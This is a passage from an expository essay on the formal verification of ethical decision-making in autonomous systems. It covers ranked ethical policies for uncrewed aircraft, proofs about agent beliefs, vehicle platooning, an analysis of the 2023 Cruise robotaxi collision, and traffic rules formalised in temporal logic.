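The belief concern(φ) means that the agent's selected plan violates φ. The belief others_violate(…) means that every applicable plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the brackets. By the third formula, for example, the agent selects a plan that endangers objects on the ground only if it believes that each untried plan endangers such objects or an aircraft. Together, the formulas establish that whenever the selected plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one that is as bad or worse.

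This is weaker than "the agent always picks the most ethical plan". A faulty agent could satisfy all four formulas even if, after the left turn failed, it made an emergency landing without first trying to return to base. The landing violates φ2, φ3 and φ4, while returning to base violates only φ4, so the agent would violate φ2 and φ3 unnecessarily. The formulas don't rule this out because φ4 appears in the brackets of all four. They would rule out an agent that landed before trying the left turn, because the left turn violates only φ1. Dennis and colleagues note that further similar properties could establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

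The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so each plan might succeed or fail. It explored 54 states, and checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The researchers left open how the method would scale. They also disliked having to give the agent extra beliefs only for the proof, since beliefs can affect how the program runs.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave the method a general theory. They claimed only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the formal definitions, which Dennis and Fisher later repeated, an ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to allow or cause ¬φ, so the principle covers failing to prevent a harm as well as causing it. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles with a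 total order, in which ties are possible.

According to Dennis, the team checked the aircraft example in three ways. The first, as in the intruder proof, kept the plans fixed and varied which of them succeeded. The second gave anonymous plans every combination of violated concerns, to check that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. This check is the best evidence that the selection mechanism works, because it does not depend on any particular emergency. The third kept the plans and their consequences fixed and varied which plans were available. The team applied it to the low-fuel scenario, with an empty field added as a harmless option, and showed that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

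The labels in that last check are coarser than the 2013 labels. In Dennis and Fisher's account, landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines each violate only "do not damage property". The ordering therefore ranks the two plans equally, whereas more detailed labels would have given the agent a reason to avoid the power lines.

### A policy entered upside down

The 2013 paper includes a shortened listing of the brake-failure program, and its ranks run the opposite way from those in the text:

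| Concern | Rank in the text | Rank in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Do not collide with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Do not collide with people | 3 | 2 |
| Do not collide with crewed aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The listing for the intruder scenario agrees with its text, so the code does not simply use a different numbering throughout. With the listed ranks, turning left violates concerns of ranks 4 and 3, turning right violates ranks 4 and 2, and going straight on violates only rank 1. This exactly reverses the agent's preferences, so it rolls straight on towards the crewed aircraft.

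Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turns left, so the program they ran presumably had the right numbers. None of the four proofs covers this scenario, which leaves open whether a proof would have caught the error.

Whether the proof succeeds depends on where the formulas come from. Suppose an engineer or a script reads the ranks from the program and lists in each formula's brackets every concern the program ranks as equally or more serious. The program ranks colliding with a crewed aircraft as the least serious concern, so the brackets for that concern contain all four. Both of the other plans damage the uncrewed aircraft, so the formula is true and the proof succeeds. The check with anonymous plans also succeeds, because the agent follows its policy.

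If the engineer instead writes the formulas by hand from the ranks in the text, the brackets for colliding with a crewed aircraft contain only that concern. Turning left does not violate it, so the formula is false and the checker reports the agent's choice as a counterexample.

A proof that a program follows its policy cannot reveal that the policy has its priorities reversed. To catch that error, someone has to state the priorities a second time, independently of the program. The low-fuel check does this in a small way, because "take the road only if there is no empty field" describes what people expect without mentioning ranks. Even so, the same mistaken belief about what matters can appear in both statements.

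The paper's rankings are also inconsistent about damage to the aircraft. Its general policy treats harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to other property. The rankings for brake failure and low fuel are supposed to be more specific versions of this policy, yet they treat damage to the aircraft as less serious than damage to runway lights and power lines. Many people would prefer the specific version, because the aircraft's owner, unlike the owner of the lights, chose to fly it. Using the general order instead would not change the agent's choice in either scenario.

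### Remote risks and small harms

Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not how severely. Landing in a field with one walker and landing on a crowded beach both violate "do not collide with people", so the two plans tie at that rank.

The agent's choice also doesn't depend on probability, because the planner labels a plan only with what it risks violating. In the brake failure example, suppose an obstacle rules out the left turn and the crewed aircraft has almost cleared the runway. Going straight on now carries a one in ten thousand chance of hitting the aircraft, while turning right carries a 90% chance of hitting the member of staff. The labels are the same as before, so the agent compares rank 4 with rank 3 and turns right.

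Every movement of an aircraft carries some tiny chance of every harm on the list. If a planner labelled each plan with every possible concern, all the plans would tie, so any usable planner leaves out risks below some threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the agent in the example would sensibly go straight on, but if the chance of hitting the crewed aircraft were one in nine hundred, it would turn right again. The threshold therefore affects the ethical choice, but it is part of the planner, outside both the policy and the proof.

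A natural repair is to give the agent the probabilities and have it compare them rank by rank, treating small differences as ties. Suppose it ignores differences of less than 0.1 percentage points:

| Plan | Chance of hitting a crewed aircraft (rank 4) | Chance of hitting a person (rank 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 90% |
| B | 0.08% | 50% |
| C | 0.16% | 10% |

Plans A and B tie at rank 4, so rank 3 decides between them, and B wins. Plans B and C also tie at rank 4, and C wins at rank 3. But A and C differ by 0.16 points at rank 4, so A beats C. Each plan loses to another, so there is no most ethical plan that the aircraft could be proved to choose. The designers could avoid this cycle by converting all harms to a common scale and adding up the expected harm, but they would then have to decide how much property damage, such as broken runway lights, is equivalent to a death.

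The best argument for the crude version is that yes-or-no labels keep the number of cases finite, which makes the proofs possible, and a ranking lets people put lives above property without agreeing on numbers. This is enough for the three published scenarios, but not for cases where the harms are similarly serious and their probabilities are very different, as they often are in real emergencies.

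*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* describes a model that bases decisions on graded risk. In its example, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. The model rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, then turns these ratings into a risk of harm between 0% and 100%. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

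The researchers converted the rules into a Petri net, a graph linking conditions to conclusions, and searched it for structural faults. They reported no missing, circular or redundant rules. They then compared the model with a reference version they had discussed with medical experts, and found that the model left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After they added these, one of two test cases still failed because support for trying again later was 0.64 and the reference required more than 0.7.

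The same technique could give an unlikely collision less weight than a near-certain one. But the structural check shows only that the rules fit together. Somebody still has to choose each rule's certainty factor, such as 0.8 or 0.9. The researchers had so far implemented only the risk calculation. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) still asks how reasoning about risk and uncertainty fits with different approaches to machine ethics, and points to work by Simon Kolker and colleagues that brings uncertainty into the decision.

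### Forbidding instead of ranking

Ghosh and Smith adapted the 2016 aircraft example in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), without using ranks. In their example, an aircraft has to get past obstacles, such as buildings and support vehicles, and take off. They label actions obligatory, permissible or forbidden, the categories of deontic logic. An algorithm then builds a model of everything the aircraft could do and replaces each step that involves a forbidden action with a loop that leaves the aircraft where it is.

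They used the model checker NuSMV to check properties of this model, such as EF(take_off), which is true if the aircraft eventually takes off on at least one path. Each check took only about 40 to 116 milliseconds with 3 to 40 obstacles. However, a true result for EF(take_off) shows only that such a path exists, whereas the Ethan formulas cover every run of the agent. The checker also cannot find a forbidden action in the model, because the algorithm has already removed them all.

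The method also fails in the emergencies that Ethan was built for. After a brake failure, all three plans risk something that a designer would want to forbid. If the designer forbids all three, the algorithm replaces them with loops in which the modeled aircraft stands still, which a real aircraft without brakes cannot do. If the designer permits one of them, the designer has ranked the plans instead of the algorithm. Ghosh and Smith leave uncertainty about the aircraft's motion and surroundings to future work.

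### Where the labels come from

The Ethan proofs assume that the planner's labels are correct, but the published scenarios show that a label can easily be left out. In the brake failure scenario, there are runway lights on both sides, but only the plan to turn left has the label for airport hardware. The missing label doesn't affect the choice, because turning right already loses at rank 3.

A missing label in the intruder scenario could matter more. The planner labels the left turn only as a violation of the turn-right rule. But if the other pilot is a confused beginner who remembers late to turn right, a left turn takes the uncrewed aircraft into their path. If the left turn also had the label "other aircraft (4)", it would rank below returning to base, which violates only that principle. The agent's first choice would then change, but the four formulas would still be true of it.

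In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) offer a way to compute violations. They write each value as a temporal formula and describe each action by its effects, so software can work out what a plan leads to and which values it satisfies. Like Ethan, their method sorts values into priority levels and compares plans from the top level down.

In one example, people block the path of a robot carrying blood around a hospital. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its top value is □¬dangerous (never cause danger), followed by □¬annoyed (never annoy people). Its goals are to arrive, and to arrive without delay. Normally the goals rank below both values, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the operators can rank the goals above □¬annoyed but below □¬dangerous, and the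 robot uses the horn. Near the theatre it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because □¬dangerous still comes first. Any such choice can be explained briefly by naming the value, or set of values, that decided between the two plans.

Grandi and colleagues also proved that the time needed to compare two given plans grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems that have no known efficient general method. They accept that in practice a robot may be unable to guarantee that it has found the best plan. Ethan agents compare the plans they are given and leave the search for better ones to the planner. The 2016 claim concerns the most ethical *available* plan, so the proof still holds if the planner overlooks a better one, and the aircraft may hit something that it could have missed.

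The 2022 framework shares some of Ethan's limits. It assumes that the environment is known and that the effects of actions are certain, and the paper describing it acknowledges that it is less able to express values that people satisfy by degrees. Its results also depend on how well the actions are described. The hospital example describes the horn as dangerous only near the operating theatre, so the software would find no danger in sounding it behind a frail patient in a corridor.

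## Correct decisions from false beliefs: the 2023 Cruise collision

The proofs about Ethan agents hold even if the planner mislabels a plan. Sensor errors cause the same problem for every agent described so far, because an agent that wrongly believes a runway is clear can follow all its rules and still hit somebody. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and misclassified the collision. It then carried out the manoeuvre its designers had intended for a different type of collision, and dragged her along the road.

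### Why the proofs stop at belief

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out the method behind the Liverpool group's agent proofs. A conventional safety requirement has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with

□B ¬bad

so that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Checking the original requirement takes a model of the world. Checking the replacement takes only the agent's program and a list of the reports it might receive.

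One of their reasons is that any model of traffic or weather makes simplifying assumptions deep in its code, where even the people who wrote it may overlook them. If the proof covers only the agent, each assumption about the world must be written as a separate formula, which anyone can read and dispute.

They paraphrase their formula, □B ¬bad, to mean that the agent never believes something bad happens, but that is the weaker formula □¬B bad. A car with no belief either way about whether somebody is lying under it satisfies □¬B bad but not □B ¬bad.

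As in the earlier proofs, AJPF checks the agent against every combination of reports it could receive, including contradictory ones. For one driving agent, these included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor could produce.

The number of cases grows quickly. A satellite agent took ten seconds to check when no thruster could fail, and 79 minutes when any of three could. The checks exposed cases that simulation had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans to handle these cases.

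### From belief to fact

Suppose AJPF has proved □(B p ⇒ q), so the agent does q whenever it believes p. People usually want □(p ⇒ q), that it does q whenever p is true. To get there they need another premise:

□(p ⇒ B p)

Whenever p is true, the agent believes it. Real sensors take time, so a realistic premise allows a delay of d seconds:

□(p ⇒ ◇≤d B p)

Here ◇≤d means "within d seconds". The conclusion is now weaker: the agent does q within d seconds of p becoming true. A car at 30 miles an hour travels almost seven metres in half a second, so the delay can matter as much as the accuracy.

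A rule that restricts an action needs the converse premise. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at the speed limit and a safe distance from the car in front. They verified

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

where A marks the agent's latest action. To conclude that the car accelerates only when it really is safe, one needs □(B safe ⇒ safe). A missed detection is the dangerous error when a rule tells the agent to act, and a false all-clear is the dangerous one when a rule tells it to hold back.

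The word "safe" comes from earlier work by Loos and others, who used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars obeying certain constraints never collide. Take a following car at position x_f with speed v_f, and a leader at x_l with speed v_l. In the worst case the follower accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole reaction time ε and then brakes at only b, while the leader brakes as hard as B. The equations of motion show that the follower still stops behind the leader if

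x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

The simulated environment calculated whether the cars were a safe distance apart and passed the agent a yes or no. KeYmaera can therefore verify the motion while AJPF verifies the decisions, and nobody has to verify the whole car at once. This approach, called compositional verification, combines separate proofs about the parts into a result about the whole.

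The combined verification is only as reliable as the assumptions that connect its parts. Dennis and colleagues assume that "safe" is calculated correctly. If an engineer left the term εv_f out of that calculation, AJPF's proof would still succeed. But at 30 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time, A at 2 m/s² and b at 5 m/s², the car would accept a gap 42 metres too short.

The constraints from the KeYmaera proof also require a moving car to brake when the distance is unsafe, whereas the AJPF formula only forbids it to accelerate. A car that kept a steady speed towards the car in front would satisfy the formula. The agent has a plan to brake when it stops believing "safe", but the published formula doesn't cover that plan.

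The rubble-searching robot from the first section shows the same step with every premise written out. To prove that it eventually finds a survivor, the researchers assumed that:

- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same grid square as one;
- it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there;
- the survivor never moves.

An automatic prover confirmed the result on a three-by-three grid. The proof fails without the last premise, because a survivor could keep crawling into squares the robot has already left. A rescue worker can read these premises and challenge them, and would presumably reject the one about sight if the survivor were buried under concrete.

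### Splitting decisions from timing in a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the compositional method to a line of vehicles on a motorway. A professional driver leads, and the vehicles behind control their own speed and steering, about five metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the lead vehicle, which has the platoon open a gap of about 17 metres before approving it. The joining driver then changes lanes by hand, and the automatic controls take over in stages.

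AJPF checked the code of the agent that decides when a vehicle moves to the next stage. One requirement is, in simplified form,

□(G join ⇒ (¬changeLane W B agreed))

G join means that the agent has the goal of joining. W means "unless", so the vehicle does not start to change lanes unless it believes that the leader has agreed. The researchers checked the special case that if the agent never believes this, it never starts to change lanes. This is enough in practice because, if the vehicle changed lanes too early in some run, the checker would also explore a run that began identically but in which agreement never came.

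Checking a single agent took about 12 hours, so checking the whole platoon this way was infeasible, and AJPF could not handle time. Kamali and colleagues therefore checked timing with Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks, on a model of a leader and three other vehicles. In under three seconds, Uppaal confirmed that a vehicle receives agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The shortest durations they quote for the separate steps add up to only 30 seconds, so the model and its description don't quite match. They wrote the Uppaal model by hand, which makes such mistakes easy.

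Their theorem for combining the two checks relies on two substitutions:

1. For AJPF, they replace the rest of the system with a version without clocks, in which "the message arrives within three seconds" becomes "the message arrives eventually". This version allows everything the real one does and more, so a property of the agent that holds there also holds in the real system.
2. For Uppaal, they replace the agent with a record of its inputs and outputs. This is legitimate if the agent's own reasoning takes no time.

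The theorem also requires that no formula mix time and belief. Engineers can require that the vehicle finishes within five seconds and that the agent believes it has started, but not that the agent believes within five seconds that it has started. The premise from the previous section, □(p ⇒ ◇≤d B p), has this excluded form. The platoon method therefore cannot establish that an agent notices something in time, so engineers have to show this by other means, such as sensor tests.

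Kamali and colleagues also left out of the verified code the procedures for keeping the platoon safe when messages are delayed and for dissolving it when the delay is too long, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space. A vehicle first claims room in the next lane, then turns the claim into a reservation once it decides that changing lanes is safe. That decision again depends on what the vehicle believes about the lane.

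### What happened in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on their reports. At about 9.29 pm, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the robotaxi's path.

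| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detection system registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
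| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her trapped body makes the left front wheel spin |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet on |

In Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the car's mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to pull over.

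The regulators' accounts agree that the pullover was unsafe. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Its order, as quoted by Quinn Emanuel, found that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. The federal recall summary, reproduced in Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Cruise Llc*, describes a collision detection subsystem that may wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash.

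The rule that the car followed was roughly this:

□(B sideImpact ⇒ ◇ pullOver)

□(B frontalImpact ⇒ ◇ emergencyStop)

The first formula requires the car to start pulling over if it believes it has had a side impact, and the second requires an emergency stop if it believes it has had a frontal impact. On 2 October the car believed it had had a side impact and started to pull over, so the first formula held. The second also held, because the car never believed it had had a frontal impact. A model checker would have explored the case in which the sensors report a side impact, found that the car pulled over, and passed it, so the proof would have covered the execution in which the car dragged the pedestrian.

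These formulas are reconstructed from the published findings. Nobody is known to have verified the car's decisions this way, so the collision does not refute any actual proof. Such a proof would still have lacked the premise that a car in a frontal collision soon believes it is in one, and the collision showed that premise to be false.

### Judgement and perception

That premise is hard to sustain even with very good perception. Suppose a car classifies 99.9% of its encounters correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no error in 1,000 encounters is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an accuracy of about 99.999%. The average also overstates accuracy in hard cases, such as this collision, in which the car's body blocked much of its lidar's view of the woman at the moment of impact.

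Dennis and colleagues propose theorems that include reliability figures. In their example, sensor readings and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, and the resulting theorem is that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that things have gone wrong. The figures are illustrative, and the conclusion is still about the agent's beliefs, so a car unaware of the person underneath it would count as a success.

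Belief-relative proof still helps investigators separate faults in judgement from faults in perception, as Fisher and colleagues claimed. If someone had proved the two formulas about Cruise's software, investigators could have ruled out errors in how the decision program applied its rules and concentrated on the collision classifier, the map and the rules themselves.

This is a real benefit, but the San Francisco case does not divide cleanly into false beliefs and correct decisions. The car had tracked the pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and a side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Most of us would call it a failure of judgement if a person drove on, even a person with poor eyesight.

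Koopman also objects to the rule. He argues that a car should not move by itself after hitting something it cannot identify, and should at least have needed an override from Cruise's remote operators. In the platoon's notation, his rule might be

□(B collision ⇒ (¬move W B cleared))

A rule could require the car to stay where it is after a collision unless it believes that an operator has cleared it to move. Under that rule, the mistaken side-impact classification would have been harmless, since the car did register a collision. Sensors can detect that a collision happened far more reliably than they can identify its type, so designers can shrink the perception gap by choosing rules that depend on less detailed beliefs.

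Waiting for clearance leaves more cars standing in traffic. Cruise was already under heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design. Clearance also depends on the operator's judgement. One of Cruise's remote operators saw the pedestrian flung onto the car, yet the company at first logged the event as a minor collision, based on what its remote staff had reported.

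Runtime monitors offer another partial remedy. A monitor compares incoming data with what the car's current beliefs predict, and intervenes when they disagree. The check for wheel slip worked somewhat like this. It stopped the car after 20 feet of a pullover that could have continued for 100, but five seconds passed between the wheel spinning and the car stopping. Verification of the aircraft monitors described earlier guarantees that the alarm matches its formula, but people still have to choose the right formula, and the need to check for a wheel meeting resistance just after a collision is easier to see in hindsight.

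Designers can also attach confidence levels to beliefs and require more confidence for some actions than for others. A car might stop if there is any serious chance of a person ahead, but move off after a collision only if it is nearly certain that nobody is underneath. In logic, moving would require B clearUnderneath, not just the absence of the belief personUnderneath. The Cruise car was cautious before the impact, when it braked for an object it couldn't classify because the object might be a person, but it did not apply the same caution afterwards. A car that can't detect what is beneath it could never meet the stricter condition by itself, so it would have to wait for help.

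Verified perception would prevent false beliefs most directly, but it is the hardest to achieve. For some neural networks, researchers can prove that small changes to a particular image do not change its label. Proving that a network reports a person whenever one is present would require a formula for everything a person can look like to a camera, including a person trapped under the car, which nobody has.

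## Automated cars and traffic rules written in logic

Cruise's engineers invented the rule that made their car look for somewhere to pull over, but most of what an automated car should do is already in traffic law, which legislators have debated and courts have spent decades interpreting. Legislators wrote that law for people. Software needs a number for a safe following distance, while the law only tells drivers to keep one and leaves them, and occasionally a judge, to decide how far that is.

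Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, split the formalisation of traffic rules into two parts. Codification puts the structure of a legal sentence into logic, and concretisation defines each of its words in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations. They consider concretisation the harder part.

### From "keep a safe distance" to a formula

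The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries base their traffic laws on, requires drivers to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned this and other rules for German motorways into formulas. They collected the relevant laws, court decisions and legal commentary, and rewrote each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Then they identified the facts each sentence depends on and combined them in a formula.

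Their sentence adds something to the Convention. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance. Without this, a car would break the law whenever somebody squeezed in ahead of it. The sentence depends on four facts, called predicates:

- sameLane: the two vehicles occupy a lane in common.
- ahead: the other vehicle's rear bumper is in front of the car's front bumper.
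- cutInStarts: the other vehicle begins to move across into the car's lane.
- safeDistance: the gap is larger than a calculated minimum.

Write ◆≤3 for "at some point in the last three seconds". The rule is then, in simplified form,

□((sameLane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬◆≤3 cutInStarts) ⇒ safeDistance)

The minimum gap is the distance the follower covers while reacting and braking, less the distance the leader covers while braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s²:

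- The follower covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m before it brakes.
- It covers 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m while braking.
- The leader covers 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 m while braking.

The gap must therefore exceed 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 m.

Apart from the speeds, every number in this calculation is a choice. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. With those values, the same formula gives a gap of 11.1 m. The UK's Highway Code advises at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 m at this speed. That advice is for people, who react more slowly than computers, but 11.1 m looks optimistic even for a computer. If the follower could brake at only 7.84 m/s², a figure other researchers use for cars on a dry road, it would need 23.5 m.

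### Proving that the distance is safe

Subtracting one stopping distance from the other can give an unsafe following distance. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s², comes up behind a lorry doing 20 m/s, which can brake at only 4 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the car needs 56.25 m to stop and the lorry needs 50 m, so the subtraction gives a gap of 6.25 m. With a gap of 10 m, the car's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's, but the car hits the lorry after about 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving.

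Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, handled such cases in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof that a person writes. They proved that when the follower is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner, the gap must exceed the squared difference in speed divided by twice the difference in braking rate. For the car and the lorry this is 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the vehicle ahead can always brake harder.

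The main theorem states that the checker approves a gap if and only if the two braking vehicles never touch. The 2017 work added reaction time, and Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the safe-distance proof so that anyone with Isabelle can rerun it. The cruise control proofs by Loos and her co-authors, described in the previous section, assumed a definition of safe distance, and this proof shows that the distance is safe.

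The theorem takes each vehicle's braking power as given, though, so it does not cover a car whose software assumes the road is dry when it is icy. It also does not show that any particular car keeps the required distance. For most traffic rules, researchers have built monitors that check recorded or planned journeys against the formulas, but have not proved that a car will comply.

### How well people comply

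Monitors can also check human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, mostly using drone recordings that each lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not overtake on the right | 99.17% |
| Do not hold up the traffic | 99.79% |
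| All the rules tested | 36.56% |

Low figures like the one for safe distance could mean that people drive badly or that the formula is stricter than the law. Bad driving is the likelier explanation here, because the formula requires only about 11 m at 108 km/h. The rules on stopping, reversing and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles all scored 100%, but only because nobody in the recordings stopped or reversed and no traffic jam formed, so those scores are little evidence of how well people drove.

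The 2016 study found a much higher pass rate on US Highway 101, where 99.74% of 3.9 million data points passed. This doesn't show that drivers there kept a safe distance, because the study assumed zero reaction time, which means that two cars with the same speed and brakes need no gap. It also counted moments rather than vehicles, so a driver who tailgated briefly hardly affected the total.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, found that about 90% of vehicles at two German junctions obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so the rate among drivers who had to stop must have been much lower. Many of those drivers rolled slowly over the line or stopped just beyond it.

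An automated car that copied these drivers would break the law, but if it obeyed every formula, it would drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect little disruption, since a computer reacts quickly and can lawfully follow more closely than a person. That seems right for motorway gaps, but quick reactions don't help at a stop sign, where the driver behind may expect the car in front to roll through.

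### Words the law leaves open

Each project had to put something definite in place of the law's vaguer phrases:

| Phrase | Researchers | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Not "endangering" the traffic behind when pulling out to overtake | Rizaldi and colleagues | Leave a safe stopping distance to the vehicle behind |
| Not "endangering" another car at a junction | Maierhofer and colleagues | Be clear 1 second before it arrives, wait 0.5 seconds after it leaves, and do not make it brake at 1 m/s² or more |
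| Returning to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible" | Rizaldi and colleagues | Return at the moment the gap becomes large enough |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Maierhofer and colleagues | Stand still for 3 seconds, within a metre of the line |
| Passing slow traffic on the right at "slightly higher speed" | Maierhofer and colleagues | Less than 20 km/h faster |

The two definitions of endangering differ in strictness, although both groups worked from German law and legal commentary. On the motorway, a driver may pull out even if the car behind has to slow down, as long as it can do so safely. At the junction, causing even gentle braking counts as a violation. This difference may be a fair reading of two different legal provisions, but it can't be inferred from the word "endangering" alone.

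"As soon as possible" caused more trouble. Rizaldi and colleagues first wrote

□(merging ⇔ safeToReturn)

so that the car starts to move back exactly when there is room. They tried this on an overtaking manoeuvre produced by an existing motion planner, and the planner failed, because it did not begin to return at the very instant it could have. They then weakened the formula to

□(merging ⇒ safeToReturn)

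which the manoeuvre satisfied. The weaker formula no longer contains "as soon as possible" at all. A car that overtakes once and stays in the fast lane until its exit satisfies it. A deadline, such as □(safeToReturn ⇒ ◇≤5 merging), would be closer to what the law wants, though somebody would then have to defend the five seconds. The researchers themselves suggest a logic with time limits for this purpose.

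Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, formalised a similar phrase in the Convention, which requires drivers to keep to the rightmost lane "if possible, except for overtaking". They defined the rightmost possible lane as the first one, counting from the right, with no vehicle directly alongside. By itself, this definition would force an overtaking car to move back as soon as it had cleared the other vehicle's front bumper. The exception for overtaking prevents that, so they had to define exactly when overtaking begins and ends.

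The rule against unnecessary braking shows how a definition can leave out the cases that matter most. Maierhofer and colleagues allow a car to brake hard only if it is too close to the vehicle ahead or that vehicle is also braking hard. Because this definition covers only vehicles, a car that makes an emergency stop for a child on the carriageway violates the rule. Children are rarely on motorways, but an engineer who reused the formula in a town would penalise the car for the right decision.

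The printed definition also contains a mistake. It has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …", which is true of any car that is not slowing down. Taken literally, it counts driving at a steady speed as unnecessary braking. The software evidently used a different definition, since almost 95% of vehicles passed.

### Junction rules for an agent

Gleifer Alves, working with Dennis and Fisher, built rules for UK road junctions into a BDI agent and model checked it. This is closer to the aircraft proofs than to the German work, because the proof covers the decisions of the driving program. The Highway Code tells a driver at a stop sign to wait for a safe gap before moving off. For an agent, a rule of this sort becomes roughly

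□(A enterJunction ⇒ B safeGap)

where A again marks the agent's latest action. The agent gets "safeGap" as a yes or no from its sensors, so the hard part, deciding how big a safe gap is, lies outside the proof. The German projects did the reverse: they settled the numbers and left the driving program alone. A complete argument would need both.

Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, then proposed an ethical agent to advise the driving agent. It scores a plan 10 for keeping other road users safe, 10 for keeping the passengers safe and 9 for obeying the traffic rules. In their example, a pedestrian is hurrying across the road while the car's light is green. Braking scores 10 and driving on scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking.

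Braking for the pedestrian is the right answer, and it breaks no rule, because a green light permits a driver to go but does not require it. The conflict appears only because the example treats this permission as an obligation, whereas deontic logic would have kept the two distinct.

In a variant with another car close behind, braking threatens the passengers and the two plans tie at 10. The agent then hands control to the human driver, who would have perhaps a second to respond. The driving agent may also reject the ethical agent's advice, so even a proof that the ethical agent always recommends braking would not show that the car brakes. The researchers had not yet implemented the design.

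### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye chose to write its own rules. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues there published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an attempt to make the legal duty of "reasonable care" exact. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, list its five rules:

- Never run into the back of the vehicle ahead.
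- Leave enough room when moving in front of another vehicle.
- Give up the right of way if another driver fails to respect it.
- Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
- Prevent any accident that the car can prevent without bringing about a different one.

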